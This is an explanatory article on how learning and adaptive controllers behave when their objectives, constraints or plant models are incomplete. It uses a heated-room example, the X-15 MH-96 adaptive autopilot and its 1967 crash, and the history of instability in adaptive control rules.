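# How Learning Controllers Behave When Their Specifications Are Incomplete

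## What a learning controller is and how its specification can be incomplete

A learning controller is a device or program that steers a physical or computing system by a rule, called the control law, that it has adjusted or learned from data. In a conventional controller, an engineer fixes the control law before the machine starts. Learning controllers date from the 1950s. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that aircraft designers were the first to need them, because their fast new aircraft flew in such a wide range of conditions that one fixed setting worked for only a small part of it. By the 2020s, learning controllers also included neural networks that learn by trial and error to run robots, cooling plants and chemical processes.

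A learning controller's specification describes what the controller should achieve, what it must avoid and how the system it controls responds. In practice, the specification has gaps. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) includes these gaps in its problem statement, where the model, the objective and the constraints "may be only partially known or entirely unknown". Learning can fill some of these gaps but not others.

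### The feedback loop

In a room with an electric heater, for example, a sensor measures the temperature. The controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, the temperature the occupant asked for, and computes how much power the heater should deliver. The heater, called the actuator, delivers that power, the room warms or cools, and the sensor measures again. The room is the plant, the system under control. This repeated cycle of measurement and action is called the feedback loop.

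The loop acts on the measurement, which may differ from what people care about. A textbook chapter, *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, gives an example. One of its authors renovated a kitchen and put the new ovens against a wall that had the thermostat on its other side. When dinner bakes on a cold day, the thermostat registers a warm house while the author is cold in the study.

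Three methods of computing the action matter for what follows. The oldest and by far the most common is the PID controller, which acts on the error e, the setpoint minus the measurement, in three ways at once:

u(t) = K · [ e(t) + (1/τ_i) · ∫ e dt + τ_d · de/dt ]

Here u is the controller's output, K is the gain (how strongly the controller reacts to a given error), and τ_i and τ_d are two time constants that an engineer tunes. In the room, the first term adds heat in proportion to the shortfall, the second keeps adding heat as long as any shortfall persists, and the third reduces the heat when the temperature is already climbing fast. Nicolas Minorsky combined the three terms in 1922 to steer ships for the US Navy. According to Hägglund and Guzmán's *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, the method accounts for more than 90 per cent of industrial control solutions. Much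 of its appeal is that it needs no model of the plant. However, according to El Mabsout's *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2022), it needs careful tuning, and it performs poorly or fails outright on some plants whose particular behaviour a model would have captured.

At each step, model-predictive control (MPC) uses a model to work out the best sequence of actions over the next stretch of time, within the constraints. It carries out only the first action, then measures and plans again. Planning helps when the future is partly predictable. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026), an optimiser planned the heating of one zone in a simulated building using known prices. It kept the zone near the lowest permitted temperature most of the time and preheated it before large jumps in the cost of heat, which no PID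 controller would do on its own. In industry the two methods are usually combined, with MPC coordinating many variables and PID loops beneath it handling low-level control.

Reinforcement learning finds its control law by trial and error. After each action, the program observes the result and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials it adjusts a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps measurements to actions, to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. For the room, the reward might be minus the heating power, minus a penalty for discomfort. Learning takes many trials and the early ones go badly, so designers often run them in a simulator. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues rate reinforcement learning without a model of the plant as having no intrinsic guarantee of stability or safety. The reward is also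 only a stand-in for what the designers want, which introduces further errors.

### When the learning happens

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it runs. In 1957, Drenick and Shahbender defined it as a system that monitors its performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. An adaptive thermostat might estimate from experience how much each kilowatt of heating raises the temperature, and reset its gain to match.

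A thermostat with no outdoor sensor cannot make that estimate while the heating power and the temperature both stay constant, because a leaky room on a mild day can give the same readings as a tight room on a cold one. It has to vary the heating to find out, which may make the occupants uncomfortable. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 and called it dual control. The controller's actions must probe the plant to learn about it, but must also be cautious enough to control it. Annaswamy and Fradkov regard the right mixture of the two as the grand goal of the field. Adjusting a control loop while it runs can also make it unstable, a danger that took engineers decades to understand.

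A frozen policy does all its learning before it is deployed. Designers train it in a simulator or on recorded data, fix its parameters and install it, a practice that *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "learn once, deploy as-is". The policy still responds to every new measurement, but the rule it follows doesn't change. This suits anyone who has to certify the policy, because the rule in service is the one that passed the tests, but it is awkward when the owner's wishes change. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) considers an organisation that approves a policy and then revises the objective, but can't change the policy because data are scarce, retraining is expensive or any alteration would require fresh validation. The paper proposes leaving the policy alone and adjusting its outputs towards the new objective, while keeping them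 close to the approved behaviour.

Other policies keep learning after deployment, using experience on the real plant to improve on what they learned in training. Even a "frozen" policy, whose weights stay fixed, can change its behaviour if the network keeps a memory of recent measurements, so freezing the weights does not fully guarantee fixed behaviour.

The distinction between these policies and adaptive controllers is partly historical. Richard Sutton and colleagues titled a 1992 paper "Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control". There is still a practical difference. As *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) puts it, "In adaptive control, you get one go." A policy in a simulator can fail ten thousand times and start again, whereas a controller that learns on the real plant has a single unbroken run in which its mistakes have real consequences.

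### The three parts of a specification

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the control problem as a cost to minimise, a set of limits to respect and a description of how the plant moves from one state to the next. These are the objective, the constraints and the model. Each can be incomplete because the designers omitted something, because they simplified something too complex to write down, or because the world changed after they finished. For the room:

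| | Omitted | Simplified | Changed after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | The neighbouring room's heating bill | Comfort, reduced to one temperature at one sensor | A new tenant who feels the cold |
| **Constraints** | A minimum temperature to protect the pipes | One limit for the whole building instead of one per room | A new legal minimum for rented rooms |
| **Model** | Sunlight through the window | A straight-line relation between heating and temperature | A window that no longer shuts |

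A controller that minimises one zone's bill can raise its neighbour's. Khabbazi and Kircher simulated a building in Indiana over five very cold days, with an optimising controller in one quarter of the floor area and ordinary control in the rest. The optimised zone's bill fell from $10.17 to $8.34, or 18 per cent, largely because that zone was cooler and drew heat through the wall from the other zone, whose bill rose by $1.21. The whole building saved 62 cents out of $40.66, about 1.5 per cent. If the optimised zone had been an interior one, with no outside wall, the entire saving would have been fictitious. The optimiser worked correctly, but its objective left out the other zone.

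Better engineering narrows the gaps in a specification but does not close them. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that a perfect description of an open environment is generally infeasible, however much effort and data go into it. Their example is a driverless car whose makers tested it thoroughly for traffic rules and pedestrian safety. The car still drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement, because this is optimal for an objective that counts travel time.

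Some gaps in the model are also more fundamental than others. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty within a known structure from uncertainty about the structure itself. A thermostat whose equation is right but contains a wrong number can learn the correct number from data. If the equation has no term for sunlight, the thermostat's estimate of the heater's effect will include the sun's warmth and will be wrong after dark.

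### The room in numbers

Suppose the room's steady temperature is

T = T_out + g·u

where T_out is the outdoor temperature, u the heating power in kilowatts, and g = 5 degrees per kilowatt. The designer would like about 21 degrees and a low energy bill, and combines the two wishes into one cost for the controller to minimise:

u + w·(T − 21)²

The weight w sets the price of discomfort against the price of power. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 1 + 2wg(T − 21) = 0, and so

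T = 21 − 1/(2wg)

The controller holds the room at 20 degrees when w = 0.1 and at 16 degrees when w = 0.02. Nothing has malfunctioned in the colder room. The sensor is accurate, the heater delivers what the controller commands, and the controller has found the true minimum of the cost function. Going from 16 degrees to 17 would take another 0.2 kW, while the extra comfort would lower the cost function by 0.18.

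The error can instead be in the model. It is zero degrees outside, the target is 20, and the model has g = 5, so the calculated power is 4 kW. But the room leaks, and the true g is 2.5. Without feedback, 4 kW warms the room to 10 degrees, and it stays there.

Feedback removes most of this error, and the designer doesn't need to know g. If the heating is proportional to the shortfall, u = 10·(20 − T), the room settles at 19.6 degrees when g is 5 and at 19.2 when g is 2.5. Halving g therefore lowers the temperature by 0.4 of a degree, compared with ten degrees without feedback. The integral term of a PID controller removes the remaining error by raising the power until it reaches the necessary 8 kW. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* applies the same arithmetic to a car's cruise control, where feedback cuts the effect of a hill on speed by a factor of 101. Too high a gain,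 however, can make a loop unstable, as when a public-address system squeals. A heater can also saturate, meaning that it reaches its maximum power. If that maximum is 6 kW, it can bring the leaky room only to 15 degrees, whatever the controller commands.

Feedback cannot correct the badly chosen weight. If w = 0.02 has produced a setpoint of 16 degrees, a better feedback loop only holds the room closer to 16. Learning can even make the result worse. If an adaptive controller learns that the true g is 2.5 and minimises the same cost again, the new setpoint is 21 − 1/(2 · 0.02 · 2.5) = 11 degrees. The more accurate model makes the room five degrees colder because each degree of heating takes twice as much power as the old model assumed.

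This is because temperatures and heating powers provide evidence about g, but not about how much the occupant minds being cold. A constraint that kept the room above 18 degrees would have limited the damage, if someone had thought to include it. Without such a constraint, people have to supply the correction. Saisubramanian and colleagues review methods that learn from users' feedback, and warn that this feedback is expensive to collect and often late or biased.

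### Accepted, restricted, abandoned

The operator then decides whether to accept, restrict or abandon the learning controller. It counts as accepted if the operator keeps it in routine service. It is restricted if the operator keeps it with less authority or a narrower range of use, such as by letting it move the setpoint only between 19 and 22 degrees. It is abandoned if the operator withdraws it from service, usually in favour of the baseline controller, the conventional one that it had replaced or supplemented. These terms describe the operator's decision, which depends only loosely on how well the controller performed. Users may knowingly accept a system with an unavoidable side effect, and an owner may drop a working controller because it costs too much to maintain.

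Some control methods have gained wider acceptance than others. In *Industry engagement with control research*, Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report a 2018 survey of a committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), a body with many members from industry. Of the 66 who replied, 91 per cent said PID control had high practical impact, 62 per cent said the same of MPC and 18 per cent of adaptive control. These are opinions, and the survey also suggested that specialists know little about applications outside their own sector.

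Published accounts of individual cases lean towards success. Companies often don't report deployments, either because the details are confidential or because they have no reason to publish, and Samad and colleagues know of successful products that went unreported for these reasons. There is even less support for publishing withdrawals. The same committee's newsletter, IFAC (2019), aims to "collect and promote industry success stories" but has no matching plan for failures. In AI research generally, *Reproducibility* (2025) attributes the scarcity of negative results to rejection by journals, the time needed to write them up, their low citation counts and funders' preference for good news.

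The clearest measurement of reporting bias comes from a neighbouring field, machine learning for the equations of fluid flow. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) covers 232 articles whose abstracts mention positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mention only positive results, 12 mention both, and none mentions only negative results. Research on learning controllers may be more or less biased, but the incentives are much the same.

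Some of the reported successes are also smaller than they look. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found 104 papers on trials in real homes and commercial buildings. Among 80 papers on commercial buildings, Khabbazi and Kircher count 46 in which the new controller ran only part of the building, none of which explicitly accounted for heat from neighboring rooms. The ratio of successes to withdrawals is therefore higher in published papers than in practice, and a failure rate can't be calculated from a count of papers. A firm that stops mentioning its learning controller may have switched it off, or may no longer consider it news.

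## The adaptive autopilot of the X-15, 1956 to 1968

NASA and the US Air Force published an unusually full record of the MH-96, an early learning controller, including its failure. The Minneapolis-Honeywell Regulator Company built this adaptive autopilot, which flew 65 times between 1961 and 1967 on one of the three X-15s, which were rocket-powered research aircraft. For flights out of the atmosphere, it worked better than the fixed-gain system in the other two. On its last flight, it drove the tail surfaces into a violent oscillation, the aircraft broke up, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

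### Why the Air Force wanted it

Tail surfaces work by deflecting air, so the effect of moving them by one degree depends on the dynamic pressure, which is half the air's density times the square of the speed. A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet (14 km). The X-15's rocket could take it to six times the speed of sound or above 350,000 feet (107 km), and it then glided to a landing about 12 minutes after release. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the dynamic pressure on the MH-96 flights ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A gain that suits dense air is too weak in thin air, but raising it to suit thin air can make the aircraft oscillate when it returns to dense air.

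Most supersonic aircraft of the time dealt with this by scheduling. The autopilot measured the airspeed and altitude and set its gain from a prepared table. Philip Gregory, an Air Force lieutenant, listed the drawbacks in *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar*. Scheduling required accurate aerodynamic data for every flight condition and sensors that worked in all of them. The calculations were long, flight tests had to confirm them, and a change to the tail meant doing much of the work again.

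Dyna-Soar was to be a military glider that a rocket would boost to near-orbital speed. It had to fly properly the first time, through regions where no air data were available, while heating altered its structure in ways that were hard to predict. So in 1956 the Air Force began to fund autopilots that would measure their own performance and adjust themselves. The designers would leave part of the model out of the specification, and the controller would make up for it in flight. The X-15 was a good test because its dynamic pressure changed faster during re-entry than Dyna-Soar's would.

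### How the MH-96 worked

The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. A circuit called the reference model converted this command into the response that the designers wanted from the aircraft:

τ · dr/dt + r = c

Here c is the rate the pilot commands, r is the rate the aircraft should have at each moment, and τ is a time constant of half a second in pitch (nose up or down) and a third of a second in roll. When c changes suddenly, r makes 63 per cent of that change in the first τ seconds.

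Gyroscopes measured the actual rate, p, and the autopilot moved the tail in proportion to the difference, K·(r − p). With a high gain K, the response hardly depended on the aerodynamics, just as the heated room's temperature, with feedback, hardly depended on how much the room leaked.

The hydraulics take time to respond, so corrections arrive late, and above a critical gain they feed an oscillation instead of damping it. A conventional designer calculates the critical gain and stays well below it, by a safety factor called the gain margin. The MH-96 searched for the critical gain continuously in flight. Its filters ensured that the servo, the hydraulic device that passed electronic commands to the tail, would oscillate before any other component. The oscillation was a limit cycle small enough to be harmless. On the F-101 fighter that carried an earlier version of the autopilot, it ran at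 four cycles per second, and Gregory reports that the pilots could not detect it.

A unit called the gain changer measured the limit cycle. A band-pass filter removed everything except frequencies near the expected oscillation, and a rectifier converted what remained into a measure of its size. In their reconstruction of the system, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the result as

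y = |filtered control signal| − k

where k is the largest acceptable oscillation. When y was positive the gain fell, and when y was negative the gain rose. If the filter detected no oscillation at all, the gain kept rising towards its maximum.

This rule treats a quiet signal as evidence that the gain is too low. The inference fails if something else adds or removes oscillation in the signal. Thompson and Welsh found in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contained frequencies that passed through the filter. Each could push the gain below its critical value.

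The designers also used the gain to arm and disarm the reaction controls, the small rocket jets that steered the X-15 above the atmosphere. A high gain normally meant thin air, so the MH-96 armed the jets when the average gain rose above 90 per cent of its maximum and disarmed them when it fell below 60 per cent.

Gregory considered it an advantage that the system needed no ordinary gain margin, because the gain changer would always pull it back from instability. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025), in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, describe the system less favourably, as operating at the edge of instability by design.

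### The flight record

When engineers tested the real hardware on the ground simulator, slack in the mechanical linkages kept small servo movements from reaching the tail. The gain drifted above its critical value, and when a larger disturbance took up the slack, the controls shook in the pilot's hands. The engineers slowed the servos to match the tail actuators, which could move at only 26 degrees per second, and made the gain fall faster when shaking began. They also added a deep filter to keep the autopilot from exciting a resonance in the tail. The filter introduced delay, which encouraged limit cycles, so they had to lower the whole range of permitted gains.

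The MH-96 first flew on 20 December 1961. NASA's pilots rated it and the fixed-gain system about equally in most phases of flight, because to them both felt free of oscillation. The fixed-gain system kept the damping ratio, which measures how quickly an oscillation dies away, above 0.3 at reasonable dynamic pressures, and the MH-96 held it near 0.5. At 0.3 each swing is about 14 per cent the size of the one before, and at 0.5 it is about 3 per cent.

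During re-entry, the MH-96's higher gain in thin air damped the aircraft's oscillations before the aerodynamic forces built up, whereas with the fixed-gain system the oscillations usually persisted. Pilots could not easily damp them by hand, because their frequency kept changing as the air thickened and a badly timed correction made them worse. One pilot called the MH-96 aircraft "vastly superior" in ballistic flight and re-entry, but he partly credited automatic attitude holding and a single stick that controlled both the tail and the jets. A fixed-gain system could have offered some of these features.

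The autopilot also tolerated changes to the aircraft. Technicians added and removed wing-tip pods, fitted a distorted tail panel, and coated one panel with half an inch of heat-resistant material without affecting the handling. On the simulator, engineers varied the aerodynamics until the aircraft was unflyable without assistance, and the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling when its gain was near critical. The tolerance had limits. When the engineers removed the lower tail fin, they deleted two feedback loops that had compensated for its effects, because the simulator indicated that these loops would reduce stability without the fin.

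Tolerance of this kind can also hide problems. Ten electronic faults occurred in the 65 flights, and the pilots noticed only one. It helped that the remaining channel could raise its gain to make up for a failed one, but the pilot also lost familiar warnings. The nose no longer dropped as the aircraft slowed, and the stick felt the same at every speed. Thompson and Welsh wrote that the aircraft felt solid until control was lost.

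The most awkward finding was that the gain was away from its critical value most of the time, even though the central idea was to keep it there. Noise, turbulence and stick movements held it too low, and slack in the linkages kept it too high for too long during re-entry. Pilots seldom noticed, because even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling within the atmosphere. This makes the gain changer's errors less serious, but it weakens the case for adaptation just as much, because if the aircraft flew well with the wrong gain, it had little need for a device to find the right one.

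### How saturation hid the oscillation

The dangerous failure began when a signal was too large for the electronics. Suppose an amplifier cannot produce an output above 10 units. A slow command of 15 units arrives with a fast ripple of plus or minus 1, so the input varies between 14 and 16. The output stays at 10, with no ripple, so the gain changer's filter detects no oscillation and the gain rises.

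On the X-15 a pilot could easily produce such a signal. Honeywell had added the MH-96 to an existing mechanical control system, and the stick was still connected to the tail through the old linkages, so the pilot could command more than the electronics could handle. Once the gain rose past its critical value, the servo loop became unstable. The oscillation grew until the actuators reached their speed limit, and then it sustained itself there.

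The two halves of the X-15's horizontal tail moved together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to roll it. When a pitch oscillation used all of the actuators' speed, none was left for roll. NASA's 1971 report describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the one it illustrates, the pilot had commanded some roll and only a modest amount of pitch, but the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value.

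### The loss of 15 November 1967

Adams was to fly to about 250,000 feet, perform several experiments and return. A pod on the right wing tip carried a motorised probe that had flown before, but never so high. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

The X-15 left the bomber at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc in the thin air and sent electrical noise through the aircraft. Adams reported two malfunction lights. The noise repeatedly lowered the MH-96's gains, which controlled the jets, so the automatic jets stayed disarmed for most of the flight above the atmosphere. No light or dial showed Adams this. The few times he had to manoeuvre, the jets had just rearmed, and the aircraft responded.

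At 10:31:34 Adams switched his main attitude instrument to a mode for precise pointing, in which the same needles displayed different quantities. He then rocked the wings for an experiment, banking further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. The noise also disengaged the pitch and roll servos for about five seconds.

Near the top of the climb, at a little over 260,000 feet, Adams began a precise pointing task. At 10:33:05 he switched to the left-hand stick, which controlled the jets directly. From then on, his control movements fit the instrument's normal mode rather than the mode he had selected, and he turned the aircraft further off course. At 10:33:25 the flight controller told him he was in "real good shape". Fourteen seconds later, Adams reported that the controls seemed "squirrelly". As he descended through about 240,000 feet, the aircraft was sideways to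 its path and entered a spin, which he reported at 10:34:01.

During the spin, the large commands and rotation rates masked the signals that normally reduced the gains, so all the gains rose to their maximum. A separate safety circuit switched off the yaw damping, which opposes sideways swings of the nose. The circuit's designers had assumed that a reading above 20 degrees per second meant a failed gyroscope, but the aircraft really was turning that fast.

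The X-15 came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the pitch loop went into a limit cycle. The tail swept back and forth through 20 degrees at its full speed of 26 degrees per second, and Adams no longer had effective control of pitch or roll. The gain changer would normally have reduced the gain as the air quickly thickened, but it did not. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54.

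### What the later analyses found

NASA reinvestigated the accident in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) because designers of new spacecraft were again considering adaptive control. Jeb Orr and his co-workers studied the limit cycle with describing functions, a technique engineers already had in the X-15's era. A describing function approximates a component whose output is not proportional to its input, such as an actuator with a speed limit, as a gain and delay that depend on the size of the oscillation.

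The reasoning can be illustrated with a simple actuator whose maximum speed is R. The demand on it is a smooth oscillation of amplitude A and angular frequency ω. If the demand is large enough, the actuator runs at full speed all the time, first one way and then the other, and traces a triangular wave. The part of this wave at the original frequency has an effective gain N and a lag φ:

N = 4R/(πωA), φ = arccos(πR/(2ωA))

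At 26 degrees per second, the X-15's tail took 0.77 seconds to move through its 20 degrees, so a full cycle lasted about 1.5 seconds. If the demand was plus or minus 14 degrees, the formulas give an effective gain of 0.57 and a phase lag of 45 degrees, or an eighth of a cycle. A larger demand would have increased the lag.

An oscillation sustains itself when a signal travels once round the loop and returns at the same size and in step with itself. The speed limit stops the oscillation from growing indefinitely, since N falls as A rises, but it also adds the delay that keeps the oscillation going. In NASA's article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, Orr warns that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed this case. The describing function helps to show when an oscillation can persist, including in conditions that nobody has chosen to simulate.

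The investigators traced the accident to management's failure to test experimental equipment in flight conditions before installing it. The more immediate cause, in their view, was that neither the aircraft's design nor the ground controllers alerted Adams to the malfunctions. An engineer on the ground noticed during the wing-rocking that Adams seemed to have a control problem, but the flight controller did not pass this on. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble.

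In 2008, Dydek and colleagues at MIT and Boeing simulated the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96 and then with a newer adaptive controller that has a mathematical proof of stability and accounts for the actuators' limits of travel. Eighty seconds into the simulated flight, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80 per cent. The MH-96 lost control, but the newer controller completed the flight. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

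That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. NASA's accounts describe electrical noise, disarmed jets and a misread instrument, but none reports a tail surface that lost most of its effect. The simulation had no jets, and a simple automatic controller replaced the pilot. It also failed to reproduce the recovery from the spin, after which the real limit cycle began. The study does show that a newer controller can withstand a severe actuator fault that the simulated MH-96 cannot. But designing the newer controller required a model of the aircraft at ten points along the planned flight, the kind of aerodynamic knowledge that the Air Force had hoped to do without.

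### How much adaptation was to blame

Adaptation contributed little to the spin but much to the break-up. The aircraft turned sideways mainly because of the faulty probe, the two-mode instrument and the silence from the ground. The MH-96 contributed by disarming the jets, which would have resisted the turn. It did so because the designers had made the arming of the jets depend on the gain, and they could have armed them in some other way.

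The X-15 had stopped spinning with its structure intact, and Barshi and colleagues attribute its destruction to the loads from the limit cycle. They also judge that Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he changed to the left-hand stick, as the procedure required. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, had already reported a limit cycle with the fixed-gain system at high dynamic pressure. But the pilot selected the gain in that system, whereas the MH-96 raised it to the maximum on its own, when Adams had no way of noticing.

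Thompson and Welsh point out that faster actuators, separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or an all-electric stick would have prevented the saturation. They still hold the adaptive feature partly responsible, because it was meant to cope with such imperfect conditions. That seems right, since although the installation made saturation possible, the gain changer's rule made the gain rise in response.

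### What became of adaptive flight control

The crash destroyed the only X-15 with an MH-96, so no one had to decide whether to keep the adaptive autopilot in service. The accident board asked for a heading display in the control room and for medical tests of pilots' susceptibility to vertigo. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the programme made eight more successful flights before it ended in 1968. NASA still credited the autopilot with several advantages in a 1971 report.

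Some operational aircraft already had adaptive systems, but Thompson and Welsh doubted that they needed them. Fixed-gain dampers had given the X-15 satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6, and designers could switch between a few preset values where one gain was not enough. NASA returned to the idea decades later in the autopilot of its Space Launch System rocket, which borrows from the MH-96 but adjusts a conventional fixed-gain controller. In the meantime, researchers worked on how to prove that a controller will remain stable while it changes its own parameters, a problem the MH-96's designers had left to flight testing.

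## Why adaptive controllers became unstable, 1960s to 2005

The MH-96 adjusted only one kind of gain, by measuring one kind of oscillation. By 1958, researchers elsewhere had a general rule that could adjust any parameter of a controller. By 1980 they had proofs that several such rules were stable, yet adaptive controllers kept failing in ways that the proofs seemed to rule out. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) judged that practitioners had been right to distrust the technology, because several approaches had defects that were not obvious at first. Most of these defects come from assumptions that the designers left unstated or could not check.

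### The MIT rule

Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the general rule to Whitaker and co-workers at MIT. Whitaker's system, like the MH-96, contained a reference model. The MIT rule changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error between the plant's output and the reference model's.

In the simplest case, the designers know how the plant responds over time but not how strongly. The plant's output y and the model's output y_m then obey

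y″ + a·y′ + b·y = k_p·θ·r

y_m″ + a·y_m′ + b·y_m = k_m·r

Here r is the command, k_p is the plant's unknown strength, k_m is the strength the designers want, and θ is the gain that the controller adjusts. Each prime denotes a rate of change. Control engineers abbreviate such a plant to 1/(s² + as + b), where s stands for "rate of change of". The correct gain is k_m/k_p. To find it, the controller moves θ down the slope of e²/2, where e = y − y_m:

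θ′ = −g₀ · e · ∂e/∂θ

If θ is constant, y settles to θ·(k_p/k_m) times y_m, so the slope ∂e/∂θ is (k_p/k_m)·y_m. The designers don't know this ratio, but if they know that it is positive they can absorb it into the constant:

θ′ = −g · e · y_m

The adaptation gain g sets how fast the controller learns. Now let the command be a constant, R. The model settles at y_m = k_m·R/b. Subtracting the two equations for y and y_m, differentiating once and substituting the rule for θ′ gives an equation for the error alone:

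e‴ + a·e″ + b·e′ + (g·k_m·k_p·R²/b)·e = 0

By a standard test for cubic equations, the error dies away only if

g·k_m·k_p·R²/b < a·b

If a = 2 and b = k_m = k_p = g = 1, the condition becomes R² < 2. With R = 1, the error oscillates and each swing is about a third the size of the one before, while with R = 2 each swing is about twice the size of the last. The plant, the model and the rule are the same in both cases, and only the requested output has doubled.

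The fault is that the derivation computed the slope as if θ were constant. That is nearly true when the controller learns slowly compared with the plant's response. But the speed of learning depends on R² as well as g, so doubling the command makes the controller learn four times as fast. A designer who tuned g with small commands would have had no warning that larger ones could make the system unstable.

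Slow learning doesn't remove a second cause of instability, which arises when the plant and the model differ in more than strength. Suppose the command is a sine wave. With θ = 1, the plant's output has amplitude A and the model's has amplitude A_m, and the two are out of step by an angle δ. If θ changes slowly, its average rate of change over many cycles is

θ′ ≈ −(g/2)·(A·A_m·cos δ·θ − A_m²)

θ settles as long as δ is below 90 degrees. Above 90 degrees the cosine is negative, so any error in θ grows, however small g is. When the command contains several frequencies, their contributions add, and whether θ settles depends on whether most of the command's energy is at frequencies where the plant and the model agree. The MIT rule therefore relies on an assumption about the commands as well as the plant.

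### Proofs with conditions attached

In the 1960s, several researchers replaced the MIT rule's slope with rules that they derived from a proof of stability. The proofs use a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is never negative and that the controller is designed never to increase. In a lecture, Åström (2020), in *Adaptive Control*, works through an example with the plant y′ = −a·y + b·u and the model y_m′ = −a_m·y_m + b_m·r. The controller is u = θ₁·r − θ₂·y. Writing p₁ = b·θ₁ − b_m and p₂ = b·θ₂ + a − a_m for the two parameter errors, he takes

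V = ½·[e² + (p₁² + p₂²)/(b·g)]

With the rules θ₁′ = −g·e·r and θ₂′ = g·e·y, the other terms in V′ cancel, leaving V′ = −a_m·e². V never increases, so the error and the parameters stay bounded at any learning rate, and the error goes to zero.

The proof holds only if b is positive and the plant has exactly the form the designers assumed. The general proofs of 1979 and 1980 had similar conditions. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls it the ideal case when the designers know the plant's delay, an upper limit on its complexity and the sign of its gain. Many of the proofs also required a certain part of the loop to be "strictly positive real", which implies that its output does not lag its input by more than 90 degrees at any frequency. Iven Mareels objected in his doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of Adaptive Control* (1986), that two plants can be practically indistinguishable to an engineer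 even though only one meets this condition.

An example in *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1989) shows how a small unmodeled lag can make the newer rule unstable, despite its proof of stability. The model is 1/(s+1), but the real plant has an additional lag, 16/(s+16), which delays its response by about a sixteenth of a second. The controller adjusts only a gain on the command, and the correct gain is 1. When the command is a sine wave at 3.9 radians per second, the MIT rule settles at a gain of 1.059 and the newer rule at 21.5. At 4.1 radians per second, the MIT rule settles at 1.066 and the newer rule is unstable. The MIT rule requires only that the difference in phase lag between plant and model stay below 90 degrees, and here the difference is about 14 degrees. The newer rule requires the plant's whole phase lag to stay below 90 degrees, and the plant reaches that limit at 4 radians per second.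 With a perfect model, the newer rule would have been the better choice at every frequency and every speed of learning.

### Bursting

The Lyapunov proof also doesn't guarantee that the parameters converge to their true values. V falls only while there is an error, so once the error reaches zero, the parameters can settle at any values that keep it at zero, including wrong ones.

Consider a plant that obeys y′ + c·y = b·u, with b and c unknown. If the input is constant at u₀, the output settles at (b/c)·u₀. The measurements then reveal the ratio b/c and nothing else, the same difficulty that the thermostat had under constant heating. Let the true values be b = c = 1. The controller has estimates b̂ and ĉ and wants any deviation from the setpoint to die away as e^(−5t), which engineers describe as a pole at −5. It therefore feeds back the output with a gain

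k = (5 − ĉ)/b̂

The real pole is at −(c + b·k). Every pair of estimates with b̂ = ĉ fits the data equally well, and along that line the real pole is at −5/b̂:

| Estimate b̂ = ĉ | Feedback gain k | Real pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −10 |
| 0.05 | 99 | −100 |
| −0.5 | −11 | +10 |

In the last row, a deviation grows as e^(10t), a factor of 22,000 every second. The estimates can drift to the values in that row because the data do not constrain them, and Mareels notes that even rounding errors in a computer simulation can cause trouble. On the way, b̂ has to pass zero, where the gain becomes infinite because the controller divides by b̂. Åström calls this division "very bad" in his lecture. A digital estimator can jump across zero because it updates in steps.

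Random noise in the plant keeps the output varying, but under a fixed feedback law the input varies in proportion to the output, so the controller cannot separate their effects. If y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) plus noise, and u = −k·y, then adding any amount α to the estimate of b and α·k to the estimate of a leaves every prediction unchanged.

The loop recovers without intervention. Once it becomes unstable, the input and output swing widely enough to determine b and c separately. The estimates return to about the right values, the controller becomes stable again, and the output settles. The signals then vary little, and the estimates start to drift again. An operator sees long periods of good control with occasional violent swings, called bursts, that seem to have no cause.

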